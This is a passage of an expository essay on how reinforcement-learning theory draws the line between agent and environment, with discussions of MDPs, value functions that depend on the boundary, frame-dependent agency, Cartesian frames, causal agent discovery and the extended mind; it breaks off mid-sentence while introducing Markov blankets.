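# The agent–environment boundary and how learners come to know which events are their own actions

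## The agent–environment loop and the line it assumes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies trial-and-error learning. A system acts, receives a number, called a reward, that scores the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to earn higher scores over time. Models of this process divide the world into an agent, which learns and decides, and an environment, which is everything else. The agent sends actions to the environment and receives observations and rewards in return. The line these signals cross is the agent–environment boundary.

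The model's designer draws that line before learning starts and wires the learner's actions to its output, so the learner never has to work out which signals are its own actions. A newborn sees both its own hand and its mother's, with nothing to mark which one is its own. Engineers can put a robot in a similar position. Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, gave a learning program control of a simulated robot without telling it what any of the inputs or outputs did. The program received 29 numbers: distance readings in 24 directions (one from a broken sensor stuck at 0.2), the battery's voltage and four compass values. It could send two numbers, which drove the robot's treads. By sending random motor signals and recording how its inputs changed, the program worked out which sensors belonged together, and it then learned what its motor signals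 did.

Even so, Pierce and Kuipers had made the program's task much easier. They specified in advance which two numbers were its outputs and that nothing changes when both are zero. They also assumed a static world, in which nothing moves unless the robot does, so the program could never mistake someone else's actions for its own.

### The Markov decision process

The standard model of the loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's best-known textbook, set it out in discrete time steps. At step t the agent receives the environment's state Sₜ and picks an action Aₜ. One step later it receives a reward Rₜ₊₁, which is a single number, and finds itself in a new state Sₜ₊₁. One function describes everything the environment does:

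p(s′, r | s, a) = Pr{Sₜ = s′, Rₜ = r | Sₜ₋₁ = s, Aₜ₋₁ = a}

This is the probability of landing in state s′ with reward r, given that the agent took action a in state s. For each pair of s and a, the probabilities add up to one over all next states and rewards. The process is "Markov" because nothing earlier than the latest state and action affects them, which means that the state has to contain whatever in the past still matters. On the agent's side stands a policy, a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. The agent's aim is to maximise the expected return, a sum of future rewards in which a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 usually makes later rewards count for less:

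Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Sutton and Barto's example of a can-collecting robot shows that the agent can be a small part of the machine. The robot's battery is either high or low, and the agent picks one of three actions: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the charge is low) go home and recharge. Searching on a high charge leaves it high with probability α and low with probability 1 − α. Searching on a low charge drains the battery with probability 1 − β, and then people have to rescue the robot, at a reward of −3. Each can earns +1. The software that navigates and controls the robot's arm and gripper is part of the environment. Once the agent has picked "search", the model accounts for the driving and grasping through α, β and the expected number of cans.

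The function p takes the action as given. It assigns probabilities to what follows an action and none to the action itself, which comes from the policy. Starting from state s₀, the probability of a whole run is therefore an alternating product:

π(a₀ | s₀) · p(s₁, r₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · p(s₂, r₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

In this product, the designer draws the boundary by assigning every second factor to the agent, which can set those factors freely while the rest stay fixed.

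Real learners seldom see the full state. Sutton and Barto also describe a version in which the environment emits only observations, and the agent must rely on its history, the record A₀, O₁, A₁, O₂, … of its actions and observations so far. This history grows without end, so a practical agent keeps a summary of it and updates the summary at every step: Sₜ₊₁ = u(Sₜ, Aₜ, Oₜ₊₁). The update function u receives a copy of the agent's latest action as a separate, labelled input alongside the new observation, so the learner cannot confuse its own action with something it sensed.

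### What belongs to the environment

Sutton and Barto draw the line by what the agent controls, so anything it cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. This usually puts the line well inside the body. A robot's motors, linkages and sensors are part of the environment, because the agent can send a voltage to a motor but cannot guarantee that the arm will move. The muscles, skeleton and sense organs of a person or an animal are part of the environment too.

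Not everyone uses "agent" this way. *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, a chapter from another AI textbook, gives a robot agent a physical body and lists a worm, a lamp and a corporation among possible agents. *An Open-World Simulated Environment for Developmental Robotics* (2020), which presents a simulated infant for research on early learning, treats the body as part of the environment, as Sutton and Barto do. Its agent is only the brain, which sends muscle torques to the body.

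Reward is hard to place on either side of the line. Animals and robots presumably compute their rewards inside their own bodies, yet Sutton and Barto place the computation outside the agent, arguing that it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. They stipulate this for the model; whether an actual machine can change its own reward depends on how it is built. The simulated infant, by contrast, receives no reward from its environment and has to generate its own, which is positive when food arrives and negative when it starves. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) allows the reward function to be inside the agent or the reward to arrive as part of each observation. Both arrangements can yield the same sequence of numbers, so a theorem about performance need not distinguish them.

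Sutton and Barto draw the line between agent and environment at the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its environment works, including its rewards, and still face a hard problem, just as a person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it. The rule also doesn't require the agent to know anything about its own workings.

### Four agents in one car

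In an exercise on driving, Sutton and Barto note that the driver's actions could be defined as movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques at the tyres, muscle twitches, or choices of where to go. Each definition gives a different agent, although the car and the person in it stay the same.

| The actions | What lies in the environment | Something the agent cannot set at will |
|---|---|---|
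| Accelerator, brake, steering wheel | Engine, tyres, road, traffic | How quickly the car slows when the brake goes down |
| Tyre torques | Road surface, the car's motion, traffic | Whether the tyres grip |
| Muscle twitches | The driver's limbs, the whole car, the road | Whether the foot lands on the right pedal |
| Choice of destination | All of the driving, including the driver's skill at it | Whether the car arrives |

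The rule about arbitrary control rules some of these out for a given decision-maker. A human driver cannot set tyre torques at will, because the engine may stall. A model with torques as actions has no place for a stall, so it would record the agent as having chosen a torque that never came about. But the same problem arises inside the body, where a leg can cramp before it reaches the pedal and a nerve can fail before the muscle twitches. Applied strictly, the rule moves the line inward until little remains on the agent's side except the decision itself, which can be about a twitch or a trip across the country. A designer therefore has to choose whose decisions she is modelling before the rule can help her be consistent.

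Sutton and Barto write that the line can sit in different places for different purposes, and that in practice a designer fixes it by selecting particular states, actions and rewards, a choice they describe as more art than science. Several agents can also share one machine. If one agent picks the destination and another works the pedals, the destination is the first agent's action but part of the state that the second agent faces. Sutton and Barto end the exercise by asking whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one location for the line, or whether the choice is free. The choice matters either way, because the optimal values that a learner tries to estimate generally depend on where the line is, as Jiang (2019) points out in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*.

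### Swapping the two sides

A more abstract definition strips the loop of its states and bodies. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, start from an interface, which is a pair of finite sets: A, whose members they call actions, and O, whose members they call observations. Each set has at least two members. A history is an alternating sequence drawn from the two. Writing Δ(A) for the set of probability distributions over A, they define

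- an agent as a function λ from histories that end in an observation to Δ(A);
- an environment as a function e from histories that end in an action to Δ(O).

An agent in this sense is just a policy that takes the whole history as input, and *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explicitly equates the two.

Abel and colleagues then remark that the two definitions are symmetric. Exchanging the sets A and O turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. A thermostat, for instance, takes in a series of temperatures and switches a heater on or off. The room takes in a series of heater settings and returns temperatures. Relabeling the signals, without changing either function, makes the room an agent that "acts" by setting temperatures and "observes" the heater, with the thermostat as its environment.

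The 2023 definition required at least two actions but allowed a single observation, so the swap can fail under it. An environment that only ever emits one symbol would become an agent with only one action, which the definition forbids. Requiring at least two of each prevents this. In the later paper, Abel and colleagues also use the symmetry to prove that an agent's plasticity, its capacity to be influenced by what it observes, equals the environment's empowerment, the environment's capacity to influence the agent.

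People break the symmetry between the two functions by using them differently. In their paper on bounded agents, Abel, Barreto and their co-authors define a reinforcement-learning problem by an environment e, a set Λ of candidate agents and a performance measure v. The task is to find the λ in Λ that maximizes v(λ, e). The designer varies the agent, holds the environment fixed and measures the agent's performance. In a two-player game, she could just as well train the other player, and the former agent would then be part of the environment. The pair of functions alone therefore doesn't determine which one is the agent, so someone has to specify it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes part of the difficulty to researchers having a canonical model of an environment, the MDP, but no comparable model of an agent, which makes the boundary hard to study in general.

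### Three questions about one's own actions

The phrase "the agent's own actions" conflates three separate questions: where the designer draws the line between agent and environment, what the system can actually influence, and what the learner represents as its own doing. Different kinds of evidence bear on each question.

A designer chooses where to draw the line, and more than one choice may be reasonable. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) use the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which an observer may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. They argue that any measurement of a system's agency presupposes such a choice. Reading the source code may not settle the question either. According to *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014), when a program is one long run of instructions, it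 may be unclear which parts are the agent and which are the environment.

Once the signals are specified, what the system can influence is a matter of fact. In an MDP, an agent in state s can influence the next state and reward exactly when p(s′, r | s, a) varies across the available actions. Calling a signal an observation does not give the agent influence over it. Pierce and Kuipers gave their program all 24 distance readings as the same kind of input, and the broken one read 0.2 whatever the program did. A learner does not initially know p, and Liu (2026) argues in *Discovering What You Can Control* that it cannot reliably work out what it influences from passive statistics, because some signals correlate with its actions without being affected by them. The extent of control may also change over time, and Gupta suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the distinction between actions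 and observations can change with it.

Whether a learner represents an event as its own doing depends on its internal model, and it can perform well without any such representation. The can-collecting robot earns +1 for a can it finds while searching and +1 for a can that a passer-by hands it while it waits. A standard algorithm raises its estimate of the value of "search" after the first can and of "wait" after the second, but it does not record that the robot fetched one and was handed the other. *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots* (2020), a survey of robot self-models, requires more for a robot to verify that it caused an effect. The robot has to perform goal-directed actions, which it produces using a forward model, a learned predictor of what it will sense after a given action.

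A car can show how the three differ. Suppose engineers place the line at the steering wheel, then fit a lane-keeping system that corrects the driver's steering without her noticing. The angle of the wheel is still formally her action, but she has less influence over the car's course than before. She still believes that she is keeping the car in its lane by herself.

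## What changes when the line is moved

Moving the boundary can change which behaviour counts as optimal, even when it doesn't change how the program runs. Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* gives the example of a program that learns to play Atari games from the picture on the screen. The picture is high-resolution, so programmers usually shrink it before feeding it to the neural network that does the learning. They can treat the shrinking as part of the environment, which then sends the agent small pictures, or as the agent's own first step in processing large ones. The network receives the same numbers and learns the same things either way.

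The network learns to estimate the optimal value function, Q*. For a state s and an action a, Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking a in s and acting optimally from then on. Suppose that shrinking the picture erases a tiny missile. If the environment sends large pictures, the screens with and without the missile are different states with different values, and the optimal policy dodges. If the environment sends small pictures, the agent receives the same picture in both cases, so they share one value and no policy can dodge on sight. Q* is therefore a different function depending on which pictures the environment sends, and nothing in the program determines which of the two the network is estimating.

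The expected return of a fixed policy, measured from the start of the game, is the same wherever the line is drawn, because anyone can estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the scores. But the optimal policy, the return it earns and the values of individual states all depend on the line.

### Two contexts or one

The same ambiguity affects guarantees about performance. Jiang shows this with a contextual bandit, a one-step problem in which the agent sees a context, acts once and receives a reward. Two contexts, A and B, are equally likely, and the only available action gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The program predicts rewards by choosing the candidate function that best fits its data. Here the only candidate predicts 0.5 in both contexts.

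Since the program responds to A and B in the same way, a designer could move the difference between them into the environment without changing the program or its data. The agent would then always see the same context, and its reward would be 1 or 0 with equal probability.

A standard theorem puts a floor under the expected reward v of the policy that the program ends up with:

v ≥ v* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx))

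In this formula, v* is the best achievable expected reward, which is 0.5 here. C describes how well the data cover the available actions, and it equals 1 when there is only one action. The term ε measures how far the program's fit falls short of the best fit among its candidates, and it is zero in this example. The term ε_approx is the mean squared gap between the best candidate and the true reward function, and it depends on where the line is drawn.

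| | The agent sees A and B | The difference lies in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| True expected reward | 1 in A, 0 in B | 0.5 |
| ε_approx | ½(0.5 − 1)² + ½(0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 | 0 |
| Guaranteed reward | 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5 | 0.5 − 2√0 = 0.5 |

Both guarantees are true, since the only action earns 0.5 on average. But a lower bound of −0.5 is uninformative when rewards are never below 0. Jiang acknowledges that a program with one action can't choose a wrong one, and offers the example only to show that the same theorem can give different guarantees for the same program.

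More data would not show which description is right. Jiang proves that if there are so many contexts that none appears twice in the data, no algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing at whether the contexts determine the rewards or the rewards are coin flips. Finding out would require returning to a context to see whether the reward changed, which is probably possible only in a simulator.

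### A guarantee that ignores the line

Jiang's remedy is to state the theory only in terms that stay the same when the line moves. Its assumptions may refer to states and actions only through the numbers that the candidate functions assign to them, averaged over data that the program could encounter. Instead of requiring a candidate that is right about every context, as the standard theory does, Jiang requires a candidate f* whose average prediction matches the average reward under every policy that the candidates could produce. He also requires that any other candidate's mean squared error exceed that of f* by exactly the mean squared distance between the two functions.

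Matching averages would not be enough without the requirement about errors. Suppose A and B both pay 0.5, and the program has two candidates. The first predicts 1 in A and 0 in B, and the second predicts 0.6 in both. The first gets the average right, but its mean squared error is 0.25, so the program picks the second, whose error is 0.01.

Under either description of the original bandit, the constant 0.5 meets both requirements and the new guarantee is 0.5. Jiang proves a similar result for Fitted Q-Iteration, an algorithm for problems with many steps.

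Because this theory constrains only averages, it no longer defines a correct value for each state. It also weakens the meaning of "optimal". The guarantee compares the program with the policy that follows f*, one of the program's own candidates, and a better policy may exist that none of the candidates can express. The Atari player, for example, would be measured against good play by something that cannot see the missile. The proofs are harder, and checking the requirements for every candidate and every policy would take a lot of computation. Jiang does not ask theorists to abandon boundary-dependent analyses, which are easier to work with.

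### Building around the wrong line

In these examples the line exists only on paper, but it starts to affect behaviour when engineers build a system around it. Monte-Carlo tree search, a planning method, tries out many continuations from the current state before each move, so it has to return to that state repeatedly. In a video game, the convenient way to do this is to copy the simulator's entire memory, including its random-number generator. Every "random" event then turns out the same way on each replay, so the search can base its plans on the outcomes of random events that haven't happened yet. Some researchers have trained neural networks to imitate such a planner, although the networks receive only the screen images.

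Jiang constructs an extreme case in which the expert's demonstrations are useless to the learner. A task ends in a reward of 1 with probability p, and good play raises p from 0.5 towards 1. He replaces the random reward with a random move to one of two end states, each with a different winning button. An expert who can tell the end states apart always presses the right button and wins however it played earlier, so it has no reason to raise p. A learner who can't tell them apart needs to raise p, but the demonstrations don't show how.

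### The argument that agency depends on a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues extend the point from value functions to agency itself. They argue that whether something is an agent depends on a choice of "reference frame". They start from a definition that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed in 2009, which they divide into four conditions. An agent is an individual distinct from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. Using a thermostat as their running example, Abel and colleagues argue that nobody can check any of these conditions without first making a choice that the system itself does not determine.

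An observer who treats the thermostat as an individual has to decide where it ends. She could draw the line around the sensor and the switch, or include the heater. Similarly, whether Bohr's stick counts as part of the person holding it may depend on what the person is doing with it. For a learning program, the line could enclose a whole neural network or only its last few layers.

The source of an action can be just as unclear. A wall knocked down by a wrecking ball did not originate its fall, whereas a bird does seem to originate the flapping of its wings. Kenton and co-authors have a causal method for finding agents, but its result depends on which variables the modeller includes. The heating seems to start with the thermostat if the model leaves out the person who set the dial, but it may seem to start with her if she is included.

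Observers can attribute goals too easily. They can credit a broken thermostat, whose output is always 20°, with the goal of setting the room to 20°, and a rock with the goal of rolling downhill. Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour face an extreme version of this problem, because any behaviour maximises a reward function that is zero everywhere. An observer therefore needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations, to separate meaningful goals from empty ones.

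Whether a thermostat adapts depends on which changes in behaviour the observer counts. It switches the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, but the rule it follows never changes.

An agent has to meet all four conditions, so Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame, meaning the observer's four choices taken together. They call the argument "purely philosophical" and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof to later work.

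### From "chosen" to "arbitrary"

Abel and colleagues' conclusion is broader than their premises. They claim only that two plausible choices of variables give different results about the source of action for some systems, and that different frames give different results about adaptation for many. Some systems could still qualify as agents in every plausible frame. For example, an observer may need a frame to judge whether a bird is an agent, but reach the same verdict with any plausible frame she picks.

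Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, but a choice need not be arbitrary. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the platform. Anyone can choose to measure from the platform, but they cannot then choose what the speed is. Physicists also have a rule for converting speeds between frames, while Abel and colleagues have no such rule for agency because they have not defined the frames.

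Some frames also predict a system's behaviour better than others. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, accept that a constant utility function, which scores every outcome alike, is consistent with any behaviour. Because such a function yields only empty predictions, they require a "non-trivial" agent to have a policy that differs between at least two ways the rest of the system could work. The broken thermostat fails this test because its output is the same whatever happens around it.

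A thermostat's goal can also be tested. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) has an observer pick a "good set" of states, such as all those in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. The thermostat counts as a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R of states inside the good set such that every state in R leads to a state in R, so that a system that enters R stays in the good set for ever. Once the observer has chosen the good set, the thermostat and the room determine whether R exists. If she decides that a thermostat set to 20 °C is trying to keep the room between 40 and 45 °C, she will not find such a set. She can make any system pass by counting every state as good, so this test too can be passed trivially. Virgo and colleagues hold that observers attribute goals and beliefs to a system, but that "the choice is not arbitrary", because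 the patterns that make an attribution possible are real.

The two tests still give different results for a working thermostat. It is a good regulator, but it is not a non-trivial agent if it would keep following the same rule after someone connected it to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Evidence can therefore rule out bad frames and still leave more than one, and Abel and colleagues could reply that the choice of test is arbitrary too. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) answers a similar worry about theories of consciousness. It concedes that the choice of criterion depends on one's theory, but calls this dependence "explanatory and empirically answerable", since researchers can compare the predictions of rival theories with brain activity and behaviour. Abel and colleagues mention that frames for agency could likewise be selected by their predictive or explanatory power,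 and if that works, the choice of frame is not arbitrary.

Sometimes two frames are both legitimate because they do not contradict each other, as with the shrunken Atari picture. In an actor-critic program, the critic learns to predict rewards and the actor learns to choose actions for which the critic predicts a high reward. The critic minimises its prediction error and the actor maximises the prediction, so neither maximises the reward itself. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that a model of the pair as one reward-maximising agent is still a valid simplification of the two-agent model. An engineer who wants to know why the critic's predictions are wrong needs the two-agent model, but the simpler one may be enough if she only wants to know what the whole program will do.

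People agree widely about which things are agents, which would be odd if frames were arbitrary in a stronger sense. John Wentworth raises this puzzle in *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?* (2023), although he accepts that agency is subjective. Crab-like bodies evolved several times in unrelated lineages, and biologists have to explain why they came out so similar. Someone who thinks agency is subjective likewise has to explain why nearly everyone counts humans as agents and rocks as non-agents. Wentworth suspects that the world contains a structure that people with very different aims all find useful to recognise. One reader of the post added that even disagreement would not prove agency subjective, since people once disagreed about whether heat was a motion, a gas or a liquid. However, agreement about agents is only modest evidence for a real structure. People also agree about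 colours, in large part because they have similar eyes.

### Otto's notebook

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue for moving the line outward from the skull. They imagine two people going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers the address. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that if it is always available to him, it is as much a part of his mind as her memory is of hers. Their argument rests on the parity principle, which holds that if something outside the head does the same job as a process inside it, the two deserve the same status.

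*Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) applies this to learning agents. All three also co-wrote the frame-dependence paper. An agent can learn to store information internally or learn a policy of writing it down and reading it back, and both can serve the same ends. Writing may be easier even when remembering is possible. Expert Tetris players, for instance, rotate falling pieces on the screen more often than they need to, although they could rotate them in their heads.

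Sutton and Barto's rule about control also treats the notebook and the memory alike, but when applied strictly it puts both outside the agent, because Inga cannot recall a forgotten address at will and Otto cannot read a page that someone has torn out.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reject moving the line outward. They accept that Otto depends on his notebook, but deny that this makes the notebook part of his thinking. They call it the coupling-constitution fallacy to infer that a thing is part of a process because it interacts closely with that process. Adams holds that the notebook contains only dead symbols, and so lacks whatever makes a process cognitive. Later defenders of the extended mind have put less weight on whether the notebook works like a memory and more on how well Otto and the notebook complement each other.

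Harutyunyan and colleagues respond by modifying a formula that many learning programs use to compute the value of an action, Q(ϕ, a) = ϕ · w_a. The features ϕ describe how the environment appears, and the weights w_a belong to the agent. They propose making both complex numbers and having the agent try to align them. The notebook could be included in the features and a biological memory in the weights, and each would contribute to the alignment in the same way. They suggest that it then makes no difference whether the notebook is part of Otto's cognition or merely coupled to it. But this shows only that the calculation works with the line on either side of the notebook, much as the Atari program can run with the line on either side of the shrinking. Adams and Aizawa can accept this because their claim is about what thinking is.

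Predictions partly settle whether to count the notebook as part of the agent. If someone alters the address in it overnight, Otto will go to the wrong building, whether an observer calls the altered entry a false observation or a corrupted memory. If he leaves the notebook at home, a model that treats him and the notebook as one agent who knows the address will wrongly predict that he finds the museum. Treating them as one agent works only while they stay together, which is why Clark and Chalmers require the notebook to be always available.

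### How an observation can become an action

In all these cases an observer moves the line while the agent stays the same. Gupta suggests that observations can become actions as the agent's control grows, in which case learning can move the line too. He uses this shift from observation to action to define what it means to build knowledge, and to connect reinforcement learning with planning.

When someone starts learning the piano, her actions are finger movements, and she observes the pitch that follows. After enough practice, playing a C sharp becomes an action in itself. This becomes possible when, for each pitch o she might want, there is a movement a for which Pr(o | a) is close to 1, and she knows which movement it is. The piano reliably produces the same pitch from the same movement, and she learns through practice which movement to use. She can then plan a melody as a sequence of notes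 without thinking about her fingers.

Under the strict rule about control, the pitch is always part of the environment, because a string can break. Treating it as her action is an approximation that is accurate only while the piano behaves as it did when she practised. If someone retunes the piano, the familiar key produces a different note, and she has to listen for the pitch again.

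## Attempts to derive the line instead of choosing it

In the standard loop, a designer labels some signals as actions and others as observations. Several researchers have tried to derive these labels from a description of the world that lacks them. Their methods differ in how much a person still has to supply.

### A table of choices

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) starts with a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment and a set of possible worlds. A function assigns one world to each pair of options. The result, called a Cartesian frame, can be drawn as a table with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each of the environment's and a world in each cell. Scott Garrabrant, who first developed the theory in 2020, defines actions and observations by the pattern of worlds in the table, which has no labels marking events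 as one or the other.

Suppose a woman has to decide whether to take an umbrella before she knows whether it will rain.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take it | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Leave it | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

An event is a set of worlds. "She has an umbrella", for example, consists of the two worlds in the top row. In Garrabrant's definitions, the agent

- can ensure an event if at least one row lies entirely inside it;
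- can prevent an event if at least one row lies entirely outside it;
- controls an event if it can both ensure and prevent it;
- observes an event if, for any two rows a₀ and a₁, there is a row that matches a₀ wherever it leads to a world inside the event and matches a₁ wherever it leads to a world outside.

The woman controls whether she has an umbrella. She doesn't control the rain, because each row contains both a rainy world and a sunny one. She doesn't observe the rain either, because the table has no row in which she takes the umbrella in the rain and leaves it at home in the sun. If she looks out of the window before deciding, the table gains two rows.

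| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take it only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Take it only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

She now observes the rain, which in this theory means that she can make her choice depend on it. For any two of the four rows, there is one that follows the first in the rain and the second in the sun. She also now controls whether her umbrella matches the weather.

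This is why she can't both control and observe the same event in one frame. If she could observe whether she takes the umbrella, she would need an option for every rule that depends on it, including "if I take it, leave it, and if I leave it, take it", which nobody can follow. The general proof works the same way. If she controls an event S, some row a₀ lies entirely outside S and some row a₁ lies entirely inside it. If she also observes S, there is a row a that matches a₀ wherever a leads into S and matches a₁ wherever a leads outside S. In any column, if a leads to a world inside S, that world must be the one a₀ leads to, which is outside S. If a leads to a world outside S, that world must be the one a₁ leads to, which is inside S. Both cases are contradictions.

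After the woman leaves the house, she can still see the umbrella in her hand, but she has already chosen to take it, and a frame for her later decisions would put it in the environment. Garrabrant represents the passing of time in this way. When Alice moves first in a game of chess against Bob, her opening move can't depend on his reply, so in a frame for the whole game she doesn't observe that reply. In a new frame that assigns her opening move to the environment, she does observe it.

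The definitions give strange results in extreme cases. If we add a column in which a meteor destroys the Earth before the woman is born, every row in that column leads to the same world. She no longer controls anything, since she can't guarantee having an umbrella. But she does "observe" the meteor, because any rule about what to do if it strikes is trivially satisfied.

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) defines observation by independence instead. Roughly, an agent observes an event if its choice of what to do when the event happens is independent of whether the event happens, and if that choice doesn't affect anything the agent cares about when the event doesn't happen. Suppose a friend lends the woman his car on sunny days, but only if he predicts that she would share her umbrella in the rain. Her choice about rainy days affects whether she gets the car on sunny ones,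 so she doesn't count as observing the rain, even if she can see it.

Frames are also useful for comparing different lines through the same situation. If Alice and Bob can each press a red button, then together they control whether anyone presses it. In Alice's frame, Bob is part of the environment. She can ensure that someone presses the button, but she can't ensure that no one does, because Bob might press it.

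Garrabrant and colleagues' theory derives which events are controllable and which are observable, but only once someone has chosen where to split agent from environment and what the options are. It assumes that an agent can choose freely from a set of options, and someone has to say whose options they are. The definitions apply to the Earth's atmosphere as readily as to a person. One could write a frame in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight while the environment "chooses" whether the ice sheets melt. Deterministic physics doesn't supply the options either, since a given starting state leads to only one history and someone has to add the alternatives before the frame's table can be written.

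### Changing the world to see what adapts

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test for telling agents from non-agents. It defines an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

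The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so with probability p = 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Changing either p or q can reverse the best choice.

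| p | q | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |

In an ordinary causal graph of this situation, the mouse's choice D affects its position X, which affects whether it gets the cheese, U. Kenton and colleagues pair each variable with a mechanism, which specifies how the variable depends on its causes, and call the result a mechanised causal graph. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness p, the mechanism of U is the cheese's distribution q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule.

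The algorithm first works out which variables to connect with arrows. It tests them in pairs, changing one variable while holding all the others fixed and checking whether the second one changes too. Since the mouse's decision rule changes in response to both p and q, the algorithm draws an arrow from each of them to the rule.

It then works out which of these arrows reflects a goal and which only a means to it, using two further experiments for each:

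1. Cut the variable off from its own effects. If the mouse still adapts to changes in the variable's mechanism, it values the variable for its own sake.
2. Cut the mouse's choice off from its effects. If the mouse stops adapting, it was adapting because of what its choice would bring about.

The cheese passes both experiments. It has no further effects in the graph, so there is nothing to cut in the first, and in the second, a mouse whose choice makes no difference has no reason to change its rule. Position fails the first experiment, because if getting the cheese no longer depended on where the mouse was, the mouse would have no reason to care how slippery the ice is. The algorithm therefore labels D as a decision, U as the goal of that decision and X as neither.

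These experiments work only if the mouse can find out about the changes. An experimenter would have to alter the ice for many trials in a row, let the mouse learn, and then observe its settled behaviour. Pushing the mouse to one side in a single trial would show how its position affects its chance of getting the cheese, but not whether the mouse would adapt.

The test is based on adaptation, so the agent it identifies can include more than the device being tested. Like Jørgensen and colleagues' test, it excludes a thermostat that keeps its old rule when connected to a cooler. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it together as an agent. Similarly, a reinforcement-learning policy that has stopped learning is generally not an agent by their definition, while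 the training process that produced it is.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm recovers the correct graph if, among other things, agents respond optimally to every change and the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way she likes. They also assume that only decisions respond to changes in the way that the two further experiments detect. This comes close to assuming the answer, since the algorithm identifies decisions by that response. Under weaker conditions, the algorithm still finds the decisions but may also mislabel other things as decisions. When a human and a robot share exactly the same goal, it merges them into one agent.

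The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues show this using the example of a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer someone builds from it, and whether that thermometer reads correctly.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
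| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

The algorithm labels the thermometer a decision when the model leaves out the blueprint. This label seems odd, but it follows from a change in what the thermometer's mechanism is. In the full model, the mechanism is the way builders turn a blueprint into a thermometer, which stays the same if people start measuring temperature on a new scale. Without the blueprint, the mechanism is the whole process that determines which thermometer gets built, and that process responds to a new scale. The two results are consistent, but the algorithm doesn't determine which set of variables to use. Abel and colleagues cite this dependence on the choice of variables in their argument that agency is relative to a frame.

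The test is still useful once a modeller has chosen the variables. In the actor-critic program, someone who models only the critic as an agent would conclude that the program isn't trying to influence its reward. The algorithm identifies both the actor and the critic as agents, which shows that the single-agent diagram was wrong.

### Markov blankets

Kenton and colleagues need experiments to find an agent. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators have tried to find an agent's boundary in the statistical relationships between variables, using the Markov blanket, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988. A variable's Markov blanket is the smallest set of other variables that, once known, makes all the rest irrelevant to predicting it.

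*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates Pearl's idea with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause movement in a house, and either movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. Two neighbours phone the owner if they hear it. The Markov blanket of "movement" contains its causes (burglar and cat), its effect (the alarm) and the other cause of that effect (the surge). The surge is included because if the alarm went off without one, something probably moved. The phone calls are excluded because they add no information about movement once it is known whether the alarm went off.

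Friston's free energy principle holds that living systems persist by minimising a quantity called free energy, which roughly measures how badly their internal model accounts for what they sense. To apply it, he needs to separate the system from its surroundings. *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* does so by dividing the world into internal states μ, external states η and blanket states b that satisfy

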